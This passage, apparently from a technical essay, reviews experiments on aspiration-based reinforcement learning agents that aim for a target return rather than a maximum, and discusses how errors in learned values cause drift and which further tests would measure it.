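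This matters more for an aspiration-based agent than for a maximizer, which always tries to reach the goal as quickly as possible. To get a return of exactly 0.5, an agent could arrive after about 56% of the time limit. If its networks learned the values near the goal mostly from agents that arrived sooner, it would overestimate the return from there and fall short of its target. Dumas's proposal to train the networks further on the agent's own episodes would correct the average for such states, but the networks still wouldn't have the elapsed time as an input. Adding the step count to the observation would be an easy way to test this explanation.

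The hard update has little advantage here because the agent's only reward comes when it reaches the goal and the episode ends, so it has no earlier rewards to subtract.

### Did the tasks favour the hard update?

The repeated bandit and the boat race probably did. In the bandit, the next state is always the next round, whichever arm the agent chooses. The only randomness is the noise in the rewards, and the hard update corrects for this noise in every round but the last. An agent that has collected too much reward can switch to the worst arm.

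In the boat race, an agent can cancel the reward from one arrow tile by wasting three moves. Dumas describes no random events in this task, so an agent that tracks its points can correct an early mistake if enough moves remain.

None of the three tasks has an event like the missed bus, after which the agent can no longer reach the rest of its target. The experiments therefore didn't test the hard update's main weakness, though errors in the learned values did expose that of rescaling. Dumas's counterexample to the hard update would have been a useful fourth task.

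A fairer comparison would combine imperfect values with chance events that the agent can't undo. The drift formula predicts that rescaling would do better there once its residuals are small enough, but nobody seems to have tried this with learned bounds.

### The missing test of the horizon

These experiments can't show how drift grows with the number of steps, because Dumas reports no comparison between shorter and longer versions of the same task. The repeated bandit would suit such a comparison well, because an experimenter can choose its length and calculate the exact bounds from the average reward of each arm. The experimenter could then add errors of known size to these bounds, or compare them with learned ones.

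Going from 25 rounds to 100 should roughly quadruple the drift if the errors have the same sign, but only double it if they are independent. The drift should be measured separately for each trained network, because averaging over networks would cancel much of the independent part.

Reward scaling complicates this test. If the maximum return stays at 1, a longer bandit gives a smaller reward in each round. A residual of 0.005 per round could shift the return by at most 0.05 over ten rounds and 0.5 over a hundred. If the residuals shrank in proportion to the rewards, the limit over a hundred rounds would also be 0.05. Which happens depends on how accurately the network learns small differences, so someone would have to measure the residuals at each length.

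### After the internship

In the abstract of his internship report, Dumas calls the bandit results promising but says the implementation is not stable enough to be a viable alternative to a maximizer. The follow-up project, SatisfIA, was part of AI Safety Camp, a programme for research on AI risks. Its announcement set out plans to study several learning algorithms and test them in gridworlds. The project's page still includes learning algorithms among its aims and lists several team members who work on deep reinforcement learning, but it has no results with learned bounds.

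The 2024 paper by Dima and colleagues sounds more optimistic, reporting that preliminary numerical experiments with a single quantity suggest that learning the reference values is "a viable approach". A footnote to this sentence adds that some safety criteria need transition probabilities, which the agent would also have to learn, but it doesn't describe the experiments or say where to find them.

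The two verdicts don't necessarily conflict. LRAR-DQN's results after 1 million steps would fit the later remark, because they concern a single quantity and bounds from reference policies. But the paper doesn't cite the internship report, so the remark may refer to other experiments. Without a description of the tasks, the targets and the size of the misses, it adds little to the evidence on drift.

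The experiments that Dima and colleagues describe use exact values. In one example, an agent moves around a five-by-five grid for ten steps while two quantities change according to its position. A video of one episode shows the agent's aspirations added to the amounts already received, which is the running sum from the drift proof extended to two quantities. Its final value lies inside the original target set. One episode can't establish that the average is correct, but the proof already guarantees that for exact values.

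They also tested how many candidate policies the planner must compute before it finds suitable reference policies. They ran 1,000 random tasks for each number of quantities d from 1 to 8, and the average was below 2d + 1 for every d. They suggest that a learning agent might therefore need far fewer training passes than an earlier method by Miryoosefi and colleagues, which appears to need up to the order of 1/ε² passes for an error below ε. For ε = 0.01, that is on the order of 10,000 passes, compared with an average of fewer than three candidate policies for a single quantity. But the smaller number doesn't include the training needed to make the values accurate, so after three passes an agent could have suitable reference policies and still drift because its networks had learned their values badly.

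Newer work on target levels in deep reinforcement learning doesn't fill this gap. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Focus on Adjusting Policies to Reach Targets*, Tsuboya, Kono and Takahashi (2024) adjust how much an agent explores according to how much of its target, or aspiration level, it has achieved. In a motion control task and a navigation task, the agent got returns at least as high as those of standard methods. Tsuboya and colleagues count a higher return as a success, but for an agent that aims for an exact average, a return above the target would be a miss.
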